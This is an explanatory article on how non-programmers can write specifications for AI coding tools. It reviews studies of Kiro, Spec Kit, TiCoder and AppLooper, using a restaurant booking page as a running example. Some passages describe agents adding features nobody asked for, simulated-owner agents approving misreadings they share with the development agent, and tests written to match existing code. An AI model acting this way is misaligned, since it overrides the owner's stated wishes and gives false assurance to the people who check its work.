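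Mancas and Mancas do not report how to correct these faults. They planned to submit them to Google AI Studio and describe the next version in a later paper. Each unstated rule would probably need only one more sentence, such as "A class can take trips only during its own school year." Where the document already stated a rule clearly, the teacher would do better to report what happened than to repeat the rule, for example "I typed a birth date in 2030 and the app accepted it."

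Clear rules can also combine in ways their writer hasn't noticed. The document allows classes from 2020 onward but only students born after 2013. Nobody could enter a 2020 class of nine-year-olds, who were born around 2011. The teacher may have intended this, but she could check each rule separately without discovering it.

The document also doesn't specify who may see the children's names and dates of birth, apart from a clause the co-author wrote saying that the app is for a single user. The authors published the app online, with invented students, so that several people could test it. They checked the database and how the app behaved, but do not mention checking whether strangers could read the data.

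The paper's conclusion that "almost anybody can successfully vibe code" is too broad to rest on one skilled database user with a specialist at hand. Her case does show that someone with no programming training can write most of a detailed specification but will still have a lot of testing to do. It doesn't show how much the specification helped, because nobody gave the same tool a one-sentence request for comparison.

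### Kiro and Spec Kit

Some coding tools make the specification a required first step. The best known are Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit. Kiro produces three documents before it writes any code:

1. The requirements describe who wants what, and the conditions the result must meet.
2. The design describes the technical structure, such as the parts of the program and how data moves between them.
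3. The task list breaks the design into steps, which the agent then carries out.

Spec Kit follows nearly the same order, from specification to plan to tasks to code, and GitHub describes each document as input for the next phase. In both tools, a person is supposed to review each document before the agent continues.

Kiro's *Concepts* page explains that it writes requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. This format gives each rule a condition and a response. A requirement for the booking page might be:

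> WHEN a customer requests a table for a Monday, THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the booking and offer the nearest open day.

The owner can read this and disagree with it. The format also requires someone to decide what the customer sees after a refusal, which "we are closed on Mondays" doesn't specify. But the format can't reveal that a rule is missing altogether.

Both companies made these tools for software developers. The owner could review the requirements, but she couldn't judge a design full of architecture diagrams. The design is where "only my staff can see the bookings" has to become a set of database rules. Kiro also has a "Quick Spec" option that produces all three documents without stopping for approval. Another Kiro feature looks for gaps and contradictions in the requirements, and it might have caught the conflict between the teacher's dates.

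Professionals don't always read these documents either. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools, and on 266 public software projects. Agents had drafted most of the specifications, and most users who hadn't made a tool themselves read only parts of the specifications or had another agent review them. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a three-line need grows into a forty-page document, and the next person has an agent reduce it to five bullet points.

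Approving a specification without reading it can be worse than having none. Suppose the owner approves forty pages, and page 31 limits every party to two hours. The model guessed that limit, but it now looks like her decision, and an agent that works on the project later has good reason to enforce it. The best way to avoid this is to keep the document short enough for her to read and leave out whatever she can't judge.

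### Does it work better than prompting directly?

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports the most useful trial, in which 72 people wrote a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o. The program either suggested meeting times or checked whether limited resources could meet a set of requests. A third of the people prompted directly. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template, which also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, how to handle unusual cases, and how to choose between equally valid results.

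| | Direct prompting | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate on rules that must always hold | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Predicted success minus actual success, in points | +23 | +6 | −22 |

The short template reduced failures by about 9 percent and the full one by 47 percent. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

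The hidden tests gave the full template an advantage, though. The researchers based the tests partly on "plausible domain rules" that were not in the task description, and grouped them into categories much like the template's extra headings, so the headings were hints about where to look. A good template may work this way, but the benefit could be smaller if the headings fit the problem less well. The difference was clear in a simple comparison of the groups but not statistically significant in an adjusted analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons.

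Participants who used the full template put only 60 percent of what they had specified into their prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking the problem through. Onagh and Nayebi also conclude that explicit specifications helped people judge their programs more accurately, but the last row of the table doesn't support this for the full template. Those participants underestimated their programs by about as much as people who prompted directly overestimated theirs. Underestimating is still the safer mistake for someone who can't read code, because it gives her a reason to keep testing.

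Evidence from larger projects is thinner. Agarwal and colleagues quote a team that compared the two approaches and found that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models.

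An agent could also write the specification itself. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixed problems in real software and had to prove mathematically that their code met a formal specification. When the researchers supplied correct specifications, success rose from 85.0 percent to between 94.0 and 96.2 percent, depending on the proof system. The agents did no better with specifications they had written themselves than without any. But *SpecFirst* (2026) reports that writing a specification first raised the share of tests passed by 6.9 to 21.3 percent across four models.

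The two results are probably compatible. The agents in *SpecFirst* had to recreate an existing program and could learn new facts by probing it. In *SWE-Proof*, an agent writing its own specification had no more information than one that went straight to the code. An agent drafting a specification from the owner's one sentence also has no extra information, so until she corrects the draft, it contains only her sentence and the model's guesses.

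None of these trials involved non-experts. Everyone in the 72-person experiment had studied requirements engineering, the practitioners were experienced with software, and the other two studies had no human users.

### What a non-programmer should write down

In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) advise doctors with little or no coding experience to start with what the tool should do and look like, then cut this down to the simplest version that does the essential job. The first prompt should describe that job, list the necessary features and give as much context as possible. People who use a browser-based app builder usually don't need to specify the technology. After the first prompt, doctors should test unusual cases, add features through small, specific requests, and save their prompts and earlier versions.

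One of their examples is a calculator for eye clinics, where doctors need to know how long ago a patient had an injection. The description asked for two date fields, the second set to today's date but editable, and an answer in weeks and days. The tool took less than 15 minutes to make and saves about 30 seconds per patient, so it repaid the effort after at most

15 × 60 / 30 = 30 patients

The description could be short because there was little to decide. Another example is a calendar of eye drops for patients after cataract surgery. It has to account for which eye had surgery, the date of surgery and whether the patient has diabetes, and a mistake could affect someone's treatment.

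Ong and colleagues therefore match the amount of checking to the risk. A personal tool without patient data needs only its maker's testing. A tool for a department needs a second person to review its logic and a named person to maintain it. A tool that patients use or that holds data identifying them needs a formal review, and the doctors strongly recommend involving a professional developer. A wrong booking is less dangerous than a wrong dose, but the restaurant's page would also serve the public and store customers' personal details. The advice comes from the doctors' own experience, and nobody has tested whether people who follow it get better software.

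### The booking page in half a page

Applied to the restaurant, this advice might produce the following specification, with invented details:

> **Purpose.** Customers book a table online so we don't have to answer the telephone during dinner.
>
> **Users.** Customers book without an account. My four staff and I log in to see and change bookings.
>
> **Rules.** We open Tuesday to Sunday, noon to 10 p.m. The attached list gives each table and its number of seats. A party keeps its table for 90 minutes and must finish by closing time. Two parties never get the same table at the same time. The page confirms bookings for up to eight people immediately. Customers give a name, telephone number and email address. Each new booking goes to our shared email address.
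>
> **Exceptions.** Parties of nine or more see our telephone number instead of the booking button. I can close any date for a private party. Customers can cancel online until noon on the day of the booking, and must telephone after that.
>
> **Data access.** Only the five of us can see the list of bookings. Customers can see their own booking and which times are free. Nobody else can see a customer's details.
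>
> **Acceptance tests.**
> 1. The page refuses a booking for next Monday.
> 2. It accepts a party of eight and shows a party of nine our telephone number.
> 3. After a 7:00 booking, the same table is free at 8:30 but not at 8:15.
> 4. When two people request the last table at the same time on different phones, only one gets it.
> 5. Someone who has not logged in cannot open the list of bookings.
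>
> **Left to you.** Choose the layout, colors and wording. Tell me in plain language about anything else you decide. Do not add deposits.

This specification settles nine of the ten decisions her original sentence left open and deliberately leaves the tenth to the assistant. She already knew most of the answers. She would probably have missed the lines about double bookings and data access, but a template could prompt her for them with the questions "What must never happen?" and "Who can see the information?"

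The five acceptance tests check whether the page does what she wants, and she can carry them all out herself. The last one would catch a staff page that anyone can open, but not the fault in the Lovable apps, so she would still need a technical check.

A half-page specification also leaves out many cases. For instance, it doesn't specify whether customers who have already booked keep their tables if she closes that date. A critic could argue that a specification covering every such case would be about as long as the program and just as hard to write.

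That is a good argument against specifying everything, but she doesn't need to. As with questions, a line is worth writing only if it is likely to save her more time than it takes to write. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) shows how much a model can fill in. Claude Code built a working coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same document. But a language model had written the specification, and coding agents are a familiar kind of program, whereas a model has much less information about one particular restaurant.

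Short documents can still add up. The projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined had a median of 19 specifications, with a median length of 673 words. A project at both medians would have

19 × 673 ≈ 12,800 words

which takes nearly an hour to read at 230 words a minute. The owner can read her half page in under two minutes, and it will stay readable if she edits it instead of adding a new document for every change.

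A non-expert will have to edit her specification, because people often discover what they want from an interface only when they see one. Several practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that their intent kept developing as they built. Kiro's *Requirements First* page treats changes to the requirements after the design as a normal part of the process.

The owner could therefore use the first version for a week, correct the lines of the specification that turned out to be wrong, and ask for a second version. She should also repeat the acceptance tests each time, because a change can break something that worked. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested two models and Lovable by having them build four apps and then extend, reorganize and modify them. It found 23 different failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

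Suppose she notices that regulars linger on Fridays and types "give them two hours on Fridays" into the chat. The page changes, but the document still has 90 minutes for every day. A month later, an agent that consults the document while fixing something else may change Fridays back to 90 minutes to match it. If she changes the document first and asks the agent to update the page from it, the page and the document are more likely to match.

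## Checking the model's interpretation with steps, tests and simulated owners

Even after writing a good half-page specification, the restaurant owner doesn't know how the model has interpreted it. She can find out by using the finished page, or the system can show her its interpretation in a form she can correct. Researchers have tried this with lists of steps, examples to accept or reject, and AI agents that check the program for the owner.

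### Turning the code back into plain language

For *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built a Microsoft Excel add-in that hid all the code. A user typed a request, an early OpenAI model wrote Python code for it, and the add-in ran the code and put the result in the spreadsheet. It also translated the code back into short English steps, which the user could edit and run again.

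In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She types "calculate average mission length". Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over two missions, so his average should be

3307 / 2 = 1653.5 hours

The new column has blanks for some astronauts, so she looks at the steps. The second step divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS is the prefix for space shuttle flights, so the code ignores every other kind. Acaba flew once on the shuttle and once on a Soyuz, so the code would have divided his hours by one instead of two and returned 3,307, which is wrong but looks normal. Commas separate the missions, so she changes the step to count the commas and add one.

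She could see from the blanks that something was wrong, but she needed the step to find the cause. The step was more reliable than a coding agent's own account of its work because the add-in used fixed rules to translate the actual code. When Liu and colleagues fed the steps back into the model, it produced the same output about 85 percent of the time.

They tested the add-in with 24 people, only three of whom had little or no programming experience. Half saw the steps, and the other half used a version with general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into parts. Everyone completed all three tasks, so the steps could not have improved the success rate. People who saw the steps took about 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others, but the difference was not significant. The number of requests, mental effort and usability ratings did not differ significantly either.

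The interviews were more encouraging. One task was to count the Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but the code sometimes counted the games the city had hosted. One participant saw "Host City" in the steps and immediately knew to direct the system to the "Winner" column. People who saw the steps also recognized partly correct answers more often and built on them. They said the steps increased their trust, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the right results.

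The restaurant owner could use such steps to check how a spreadsheet adds up her takings, because she knows what each column means. Describing a whole booking page would take either hundreds of steps or a summary that left most of them out. She also can't tell from the steps that a rule is missing, just as she couldn't from a plan or a specification.

### Answering yes or no to an example

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, has the user judge an example instead of an explanation. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the method and tested it only with simulated answers. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. The system runs every test on every program, picks a test that splits the programs as evenly as possible between passing and failing, and asks the user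 whether the proposed output is right. It then drops the programs whose results conflict with the user's answer.

This example adapts one from Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026). The owner wants to thank her regulars and asks for a list of customers who came on both Friday and Saturday. Friday's bookings are Ruth, Omar and Omar again, because he came for lunch and dinner. Saturday's are Omar, Omar and Lena.

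| Program | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lists each shared name once | Omar |
| B | Repeats a shared name as often as it appears on both days | Omar, Omar |
| C | Keeps every Friday booking whose name is also on Saturday's list | Omar, Omar |

The system shows her the two days' bookings and asks, "Should the result be Omar, Omar?" She says no, because Omar needs only one thank-you. The system then drops B and C and keeps A. If she had said yes, it would have dropped A and needed another example to separate B from C, such as a Saturday when Omar came once.

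TiCoder scores a test by dividing the size of the smaller group of programs by the size of the larger one. This test scores 1/2, the highest score possible with three programs. A test in which nobody came twice would score 0/3 = 0, because all three programs would give the same result.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, they had to pick the correct program from five suggestions. In one task they saw only the five programs. In another they first accepted or rejected two examples, and in the third they supplied the examples' outputs themselves.

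| | No examples | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental effort, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Accepting or rejecting examples significantly improved accuracy, and both kinds of example significantly reduced effort. The other differences could be due to chance.

Supplying an output was harder than confirming one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4 and 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some of them would also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. A wrong answer makes the system drop every correct program, so users need a way to skip an example they aren't sure about.

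The owner can answer the question about Omar as well as any programmer, but the participants in this study still had to read the remaining programs and choose one, which she couldn't do. A product for non-experts would have to keep asking questions until the remaining programs all behaved the same way, or choose one for her. This might not take many questions. In a simulation where every answer was correct, one question raised GPT-4's success on short exercises from 67 to 82 percent, and four more raised it only to 84 percent.

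### When every candidate makes the same guess

More recent work has tried to make the questions easier to answer and to ask them where they matter. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests asking people for feedback only where the expected behavior is ambiguous and keeping their answers with the tests.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaced individual examples with multiple-choice questions about general behavior. For the thank-you list, the question might be, "If a customer came several times, should their name appear once or once per visit?" Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1 percent of questions about particular inputs and outputs. The tool found the right program in all 157 test tasks, but the researchers had ensured that the right program was always among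 the candidates.

A real model might never write the version that lists Omar once. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that models often settle on a single reading of a vague request, even when they write the program many times. After researchers made a set of simple exercises vaguer, models consistently settled on a wrong reading in 23 to 55 percent of them, up from 10 or 11 percent. If all the candidate programs list Omar twice, no test can separate them, so TiCoder has no useful question to ask.

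*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gets around this by creating the disagreement on purpose. The model first lists the decisions that the request leaves open. For each decision, it writes two throwaway programs that make different choices and runs them to find an input on which their results differ. The user picks the result she wants, and the system keeps her choice as a permanent test.

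One of Mitsui's examples is a program that calculates the volume of a sphere from its radius. A radius of 3.5 gives the same result in both versions, so it doesn't help the user choose between them. A radius of −2 produces an error in one version and a volume of −33.51 in the other, and the user can say which she prefers. For the booking page, the system might show the owner this question: "Two customers request the last table in the same second. Should one of them get it, or both?" She would answer immediately, although she would probably never have raised it herself.

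Across 40 small tasks, one model found an example that isolated the intended decision 85 percent of the time, and another did so 90 percent of the time. Mitsui also had models write 600 ordinary sets of tests from the same requests, and 43 percent had no test that would show which option the program implemented. Tests that a model writes after the code are an even weaker check, because they tend to record whatever the code already does.

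The drawback is the number of questions. When Mitsui asked a model to review requests for open decisions, the model always found the intended one. But a typical review listed seven points, and only 17 percent of all points concerned that decision. No users took part, so it is unclear how many of these questions a restaurant owner would tolerate.

All these systems work best on small functions that turn an input into a result. Lahiri notes that writing many candidate versions becomes expensive for larger programs. Appearance is also hard to test this way. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) has models ask yes-or-no questions about how a web page should look, but the answers come from a screenshot of the finished page, which the owner doesn't have.

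### AppLooper's simulated users and owner

He, Liang and Liang (2026), in *AppLooper*, tested a system that builds whole apps for people with little programming experience. The owner describes who the app is for, what kind of app it is and what problem it should solve, then confirms a short statement of the requirement. A development agent writes the app, and three kinds of agent check each version:

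- Virtual users are four to eight invented people, such as an office worker on a phone, who carry out ordinary tasks in a browser and report any problems.
- A testing agent repeats earlier failures, runs tests and can read the code, but can't change it.
- An owner-intent agent stands in for the owner. It compares each of her new requests with what she has said before, and later tries the revised app to see whether it does what she asked.

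The owner-intent agent may rely only on the owner's statements and must abstain if those statements don't settle the matter. The real owner can try the app at any point, and only she can approve it.

In one example, a virtual user of a to-do app found that reminders always came 15 minutes before a deadline. The real owner then asked for a choice of 5, 15 or 30 minutes, and for a filter for tasks due today. After the revision, the owner-intent agent found the filter but couldn't confirm the 5- and 30-minute options, so it sent the app back to the development agent.

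### What 30 app owners preferred

Thirty people each had their own app idea built twice, once by AppLooper and once by a simpler system. In the simpler system, Claude Code also revised the app in a loop, responding to the owner's comments and a separate evaluator's findings. AppLooper added the three kinds of checking agent and a record of which changes and checks followed each comment. Participants rated their programming experience at 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, although a third were students or professionals in computing.

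| | AppLooper | Simpler loop | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better app overall | 20 | 3 | 7 |
| More trusted at release | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| Would use to build another app | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Easier to understand | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The first two results were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also rated each system from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, including these:

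| | AppLooper | Simpler loop |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished app | 3.80 | 3.17 |
| Finished app is easy to use | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| System made the task easier | 3.73 | 3.17 |
| Difficulty keeping up with changes | 2.90 | 2.73 |
| Feeling of making the app together | 3.37 | 3.40 |

None of the 15 differences remained significant after correction, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the direct choices.

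AppLooper typically took 18.3 hours to produce the version the owner would judge, compared with 56 minutes for the simpler loop, and its models processed about 11 times as much text. Some of the preference for its apps may therefore come from the extra work rather than the particular roles. A fairer test would give the simpler loop the same amount of computation.

The result on trust is also hard to interpret. Participants could see which system had the extra agents, and one felt "more at ease" because other agents had helped to verify the app. But 11 people reported at least one fault or stall in their AppLooper app and 10 did in the other, so these reports don't suggest that AppLooper's apps were more reliable. Neither system recorded any final version as meeting its own readiness criteria, yet the owners judged 29 of the 30 AppLooper apps and 28 of the 30 others ready to release. Either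 the criteria were too strict or the owners were too easily satisfied, and He and colleagues can't tell which because nobody independent assessed the apps.

Ten participants said AppLooper's feedback made them less inclined to try the app again themselves, compared with three for the simpler loop. Skipping this check saves them work if the agents are right, but no one else checking the app knows what they want.

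Fifteen participants, half of the total, found their AppLooper app somewhat different from the problem they had first wanted to solve, compared with 11 for the simpler loop. Eight of the 15 still preferred the AppLooper version. One participant was pleased with features they "hadn't thought of initially", while another objected to additions that nobody had requested.

### What a simulated owner cannot know

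An agent that simulates the restaurant owner can check the software only against what she wrote. If she wrote that she closes on Mondays, the agent can try to book a table on a Monday and report a fault if the booking succeeds. This is useful because coding agents often fail to follow clear instructions. But the agent has no basis for reporting that fault if she never mentioned Mondays.

It could guess what she would want, but in AppLooper the same model plays every role, so the simulated owner may well make the same guess as the development agent. Suppose the development agent misreads 30 percent of the open decisions, and the simulated owner shares its misreading 80 percent of the time. If the simulated owner approves every correct reading and every misreading it shares, the chance that an approved decision is still wrong is

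0.3 × 0.8 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 26 percent

The simulated owner's approval has lowered the risk by only about four percentage points, and it may lead the real owner to check less carefully. If the simulated owner shared only 20 percent of the misreadings, the risk would fall to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, and He and colleagues did not measure how often their agents made the same mistake.

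Using a different model for the simulated owner would probably help. Mitsui cites a study called Orchid, in which pairs of programs written from the same ambiguous request behaved differently on 28 percent of inputs when one model wrote both, and on 57 percent when two different models wrote them. But the disagreement shows only that a decision is needed, and the real owner still has to make it.

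AppLooper labels the simulated owner's findings as simulated, and the real owner can overrule them. In one case, the owner of a research-news app complained that it had no sample articles. The simulated owner later confirmed that two had appeared, but the real owner still sent the app back for revision.

Virtual users seem more promising for finding unstated requirements, because they only have to run into a problem, and the real owner can decide whether it matters. A virtual customer trying to book for twelve might discover the limit of eight before a real customer does. But virtual users only try behavior the model generates, so they may never linger over dinner on a Friday, as the restaurant's regulars do.

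The virtual customers would also miss the security fault found in the Lovable apps. He et al. tell them to work through the visible page and not to send requests to the server directly. This makes them more like ordinary customers, but it rules out the kind of request that exposed other people's data. The testing agent can read the code and might find the fault, but its instructions don't cover security, and the study reports no security results. For a page that stores customers' telephone numbers, an agent that plays a nosy stranger and is allowed to send direct requests would probably be more useful than another virtual customer.
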